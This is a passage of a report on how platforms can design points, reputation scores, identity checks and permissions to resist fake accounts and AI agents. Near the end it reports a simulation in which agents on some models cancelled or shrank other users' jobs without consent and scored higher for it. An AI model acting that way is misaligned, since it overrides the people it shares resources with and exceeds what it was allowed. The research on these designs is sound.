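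ERC-8004's validation registry could fill that gap by recording checks from parties that had examined the work themselves. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains by May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held too little data to study. Users therefore had only the ratings in the standard's first months. Such checks take more work than a rating, since someone has to repeat the job or prove that the agent ran the right program. The standard's designers expected people to choose a level of checking that suited the risk of the task, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing an illness.

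## Designing points and permissions for AI agents

A false rating under ERC-8004 typically costs a few cents or less, so an operator can profit from thousands of them even if each is worth very little. A platform that admits AI agents can make false ratings less profitable in several ways. The following inequality is an illustration, not a research result.

Suppose an operator opens *n* accounts to farm points. Each account brings the operator a benefit *b* and costs *c* to open and run. The platform catches the operator with probability *q* and then imposes a loss *L*. On average, farming pays when

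*n*(*b* − *c*) > *qL*.

If the operator runs 50 accounts that each bring in $3 and cost $1, the accounts earn $100 after costs. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a loss of $200 if caught, the expected loss is $40, so the operator comes out $60 ahead on average. The platform could make this unprofitable by doing any one of the following: raising the cost of each account above $2.20, cutting what each account brings in below $1.80, limiting the operator to fewer than 20 accounts, detecting more than half of such farms, or raising the loss above $500.

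A fixed loss is a weak deterrent because the operator can offset it by adding accounts. With 500 accounts, the left side is $1,000 and the right side is still $40. If a ban instead wipes out the benefit from every account, *L* equals *nb*, and farming pays when *b* − *c* > *qb*, however many accounts there are. At the same prices, the platform would have to catch two farms in three to make farming unprofitable. Raising *c* above *b* works without any detection, but honest members usually have to pay *c* too.

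Upvotes can be very cheap to buy. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 each and estimates that about 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Evidence from live communities |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, waiting periods and other dues | Raises *c* | Yes, with people |
| Points that members spend | Lowers *b* | Yes, in computing networks |
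| Limits on approval from linked accounts | Lowers *b* as *n* grows | Partial, since researchers only simulated the attacks |
| Filtering who deals with whom | Lowers *b* | None |
| Ranking by the weakest signal | Lowers *b* | None |
| Identifiers that link agents to operators | Raises *q* and *L* | Yes, within single sites |
| Proof of personhood | Limits *n* | Partial, for accounts that Reddit suspects |
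| Separate scores, rate limits and narrow permissions | Lowers *b* | Yes, on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow |
| Charging operators for review | Raises *c* | None |

### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a community whose members can change names freely has to treat newcomers worse than established members. In their model, members meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A member who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members. Everyone can see the full record behind every name, but a new name is free.

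With permanent names, members could punish only those who had cheated, and nearly everyone would cooperate. With free names, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers have to be worse off. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. The average payoff per round is then close to

1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of members leave after each round, this is 0.947, about 5 per cent less than with permanent names. No stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community whose members occasionally make mistakes. Somebody in such a community slips up in almost every round, so a rule that punishes newcomers only after someone has cheated would still punish them almost all the time.

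Dues that take up a member's time hardly deter software, so money is the obvious substitute. However, a fee high enough to deter wealthy members may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, losing a unit of money hurts a poor member as much as losing a point, but hurts a wealthy member only a hundredth as much. Cheating once gains 1 extra point, so the fee would have to reach 100 units to stop a wealthy member from cheating and rejoining. No poor member would pay that, because a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 points. Operators of AI agents range from students to large companies, so a flat fee would have the same problem.

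The evidence from live communities is about people. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers traded Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw studied communities that began to require an account. Opening one takes only a minute or so, but the requirement deterred good contributions as well as vandalism.

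### Points that members spend

On Maze, every transfer created points, so two accounts could accumulate them by swapping files. In a scrip system, the member who asks for help pays the member who provides it. This moves points without creating any, so two accounts that pay each other equal amounts finish with the same balances they started with.

In *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006) worked out that self-interested members would each work until they had saved some threshold number of points, *k*, and then stop. As with credit on private trackers, the system works badly with too few points or too many.

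Newcomers should start with nothing, or every new account becomes a source of free points. The file-sharing network Kazaa made a similar mistake when it gave newcomers an average rating. Users ran their ratings down, deleted their stored data and came back as new users.

Extra accounts still help their owner, because each one improves the chance of getting paid work. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, calculated by how much. If *r* is a member's chance of earning a point in a round divided by the chance of needing to spend one, the share of requests the member can pay for is

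(*r* − *r*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *r*^(*k*+1)),

or *k*/(*k* + 1) when *r* is 1. Someone who stops working at five points and has an *r* of 0.5 can pay for 49 per cent of requests. A second account roughly doubles *r*, which raises the share to 83 per cent. Four accounts raise it to 98 per cent, and four more add almost nothing.

A modest cost per account should therefore deter most members from opening many. This reasoning applies to people who want the services that points buy, but an operator who sells points for money would still want more. The researchers also warn that extra accounts take work from members with only one, which gives those members more reason to open others.

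Free help can undermine a scrip system as well. With one plausible set of numbers, Friedman and colleagues found that about 1,145 members who always helped for nothing would leave everyone else with no reason to help. AI agents that answered every question for free could also remove people's reason to help.

Real computing networks have used scrip, and Kash and colleagues cite one deployed system whose users tried to manipulate its auctions. Stack Overflow's bounties are a small example from an online community, but users have gamed them, which shows that awarding a bounty for an answer doesn't prove the answer was worth it.

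### Capping the gain from extra accounts

MeritRank (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is a reputation algorithm that limits what Sybil accounts can gain without trying to identify them. It calculates scores from random walks through a network of past approvals. Each walk starts at an account that is already trusted, moves to an account its owner has approved of, and continues from there in the same way. An account's score depends on how often walks reach it.

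At each step, the walk stops with a fixed probability. If that is 40 per cent, a walk that has reached an attacker's main account continues for an average of at most

0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1.5

more steps. However many Sybil accounts the attacker attaches, they share at most 1.5 visits for each visit to the main account. A second rule reduces the scores of accounts that walks reach mainly through one other account. If it halves the Sybil accounts' scores, the limit falls to 0.75.

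The researchers simulated attacks on a network of 2,057 members, using almost three years of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, a blockchain project. Both rules reduced attackers' gains. Gradually reducing the weight of old approvals increased those gains, because an attacker can create new approvals every week. This is awkward for platforms that want an account's recent conduct to count for more. The rule against single connections also hurts an honest newcomer whose only supporter is an established member.

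In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) added MeritRank to the file-sharing program Tribler and collected data on 27,259 participants over a year. The median participant had dealt with only one other, and the average participant could rank 600 to 1,000 others, less than 4 per cent of the network. An agent with an excellent record would therefore have been unknown to almost everyone. The researchers tested Sybil attacks only in a simulation of the Bitcoin network, where a selfish participant and its Sybil accounts ranked about 12 per cent higher than they deserved.

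### A guarantee for every honest group

Christiano (2014) proved in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* that honest members can do almost as well as if they had dealt only with one another from the start, even if they are a minority and nobody knows who they are.

In this scheme, a central planner keeps a probability for every pair of accounts and uses it to decide whether to let them deal with each other. All the probabilities start at 1. The planner lowers and raises them as members report how their dealings went. After *T* proposed dealings among *N* accounts, the honest group's expected total shortfall is at most a constant times

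ρ ∛(*NT*²),

where ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one dealing. As members deal more often, the bound per dealing shrinks, halving with each eightfold increase. The guarantee covers every honest group at the same time, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist.

Christiano assumes that members can verify who sent a message, broadcast to everyone and share a source of random numbers. An operator can still open many accounts, and each dishonest account adds to the possible shortfall. If only one account in ten is honest, the bound on each honest member's shortfall is ten times what it would be if all were honest. The scheme also relies on honest members following the protocol even when they could gain by breaking it. Newcomers pay no dues, unlike in Friedman and Resnick's model, but established members bear the losses involved in finding out who is dishonest. The guarantee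 has been proved mathematically, but nobody has tested the scheme in a live community.

### Ranking by the weakest signal

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, from November 2026, argues that a platform should score each account on several signals and rank it by its lowest score. For example, an account might score 40 for recognition, 50 for the trustworthiness of its supporters and 60 for support from outside its own circle. If approval from fake accounts then raised the first score to 90 and lowered the second to 10, the account's average would rise from 50 to about 53, but its lowest score would drop from 40 to 10.

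The paper simulated such attacks for a newcomer with one strong publication. Adding 400 approvals from fake accounts raised the newcomer's rank by 42 percentile points when the platform averaged the signals, but lowered it by 62 when the platform used their minimum. Small attacks still worked, since adding five machine-generated papers raised an account's rank by 1 to 3 points across the types of author tested. Adding 20 lowered it by 15 to 51 points.

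This protection disadvantages honest members. The correlation between their rank and the true quality of their work was 0.51 with the minimum and 0.62 with the average. About 5 per cent of honest accounts lost enough rank to need human review. In a population that included people with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast reading, the rate was 9.5 per cent for them and 3.5 per cent for everyone else. About 23 per cent of honest accounts would have ranked higher if they had started again under a new name, so they still had an incentive to whitewash.

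The simulation also revealed a problem with rewarding accurate reviews, which would affect sites that give points for verification. Members who endorsed papers at random gained an advantage, because each endorsement brought the paper more readers, some of whom approved of it. Counting approvals per independent reader removed the advantage. All these results come from synthetic data, and nobody has built the full system.

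### Linking agents to their operators

A platform can punish an operator more effectively if it knows which agents belong to that operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, which indicate that an AI agent is involved and can link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. If one agent cheats, the platform can then suspend all of its operator's agents, so an operator with more agents loses more.

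Wikipedia and Stack Overflow for Agents already link each agent to a responsible account. Systems that work across many sites are much less developed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to know whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. An identifier may therefore help an injured party find the operator without establishing what the operator owes.

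Operators may object that identification exposes them to harassment or retaliation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require making the identity public. Sites could see only a stable pseudonym, which would be enough for them to suspend all of one operator's agents together.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that hides operators' identities from the businesses involved and reserves disclosure for a legally authorised body. The system protects operators from hostile forums but not from the state, so its value depends on how well the law restrains that body.

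### Proving that a member is a person

*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes letting people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person one credential, so a site that requires it can limit each person to one account. The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Both limits held at the time but need rechecking as AI improves.

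The idea resembles the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers that Friedman and Resnick designed in 2001. They explained the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A member writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already received an identifier for the community, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet.
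3. The member removes the sheet and shows the community a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen.

The issuer could still guess who owns a pseudonym if the member uses it immediately, so the member should wait a random time before using it. Having a separate pseudonym for each community also keeps a member's activity in an AIDS support group, for example, from being linked to their activity on a chess site.

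Privacy advocates have nevertheless criticised personhood credentials. Another objection is that people without identity documents, or those afraid to approach an issuer, could lose access. *Personhood credentials* responds that there could be many kinds of issuer. The November 2026 paper would also admit people whom existing members vouch for or who earn recognition from several communities. An AI agent could perhaps earn such recognition too, so making access easier for excluded people may also make it easier for fake accounts.

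A credential can't prove that its holder writes their own posts. The holder could lend it to an agent or rent it out, and the rental price would then become part of *c*. Reddit uses a limited version of the safeguard. According to Novaknown, it asks for proof of a person only from accounts it already suspects are bots. This spares most members the check but misses any bot that doesn't arouse suspicion.

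### Scores, limits and permissions for agents

A platform can also assume that some agents will behave badly and limit what they gain. If it keeps agents' scores separate, as Wikipedia does with bots' edit counts, operators can't use an agent's speed to gain privileges meant for experienced people. To offset the disadvantages of disclosure, the platform could offer declared agents a faster interface or permission to do specific tasks.

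An agent's score should include the amount of evidence behind it. The November 2026 paper uses an existing method that turns *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones into two figures:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with eight successes and no failures has a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20, while an agent with 98 successes and no failures has a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Keeping a separate score for each type of task would stop an agent from using a record of fixing links to gain trust as a medical writer.

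Rate limits such as Stack Overflow's daily cap on points and Wikipedia's limit on bot edits already work in live communities. Their strength depends on how well the community limits the number of accounts, because an operator with 50 accounts, each limited to ten posts a day, can publish 500 posts a day. The limit should therefore apply to each operator across all accounts.

The November 2026 paper also proposes basing limits on human reading speed. At 238 words a minute, a person needs about 29 minutes to read a 7,000-word paper, so a review posted after five minutes can't come from someone who read it all. A language model can read that much in seconds, so a quick review from a declared agent isn't suspicious. The platform still has to limit how many reviews the agent posts, because people have to read them.

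Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. Wikipedia approves bots for one task at a time, which suits bots with fixed rules. But an AI agent that can reinterpret its task needs limits that the platform's software enforces, such as access to only one type of page or a review queue for its posts.

A platform could charge the operator for the time that review takes. If ten minutes of an expert's time is worth $5, the platform could take a $5 deposit for each machine-written answer and return it if the answer proves useful. In the earlier example, 18 of 60 pasted answers received an upvote. If the platform returned only those 18 deposits, the poster would lose the other 42, or $210.

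Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit don't require such deposits from operators, so the idea is untested there. As with entry fees, a deposit that a company would happily pay might exclude a student with a useful agent. If reviewers kept the lost deposits, they would gain by rejecting good work. Friedman and Resnick suggest giving entry fees to charity, and doing the same with lost deposits would remove that incentive.

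### When every member has an agent

Honest agents can also make a community worse off if each one serves a different member. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 77 situations in which users' requests competed for a shared resource. It compared one coordinator agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

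The results below are for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

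Larger teams sharing a computing budget often failed because most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a system that awarded points for completed work would reward agents for overriding other people's requests.

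Simple checks helped in some settings. In the group orders and bookings, the special request almost always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but often only after that agent had paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73 per cent of the Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without any change. When only one agent was allowed to pay, 47 per cent succeeded.

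In the clinic simulation, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' result to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's, so giving each user an agent is not always worse than using a coordinator. Nobody in these simulations earned points or a reputation. On an open site, no single operator controls everyone's agents, so a coordinator may not be possible.

Agents may also all choose the same work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that saw the same record often crowded into one option. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another, but made little or no difference for two others. Giving the whole group the same number didn't have this benefit. A platform could similarly try assigning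 agents different tasks instead of showing them all the same list, though the experiment did not involve a live community.
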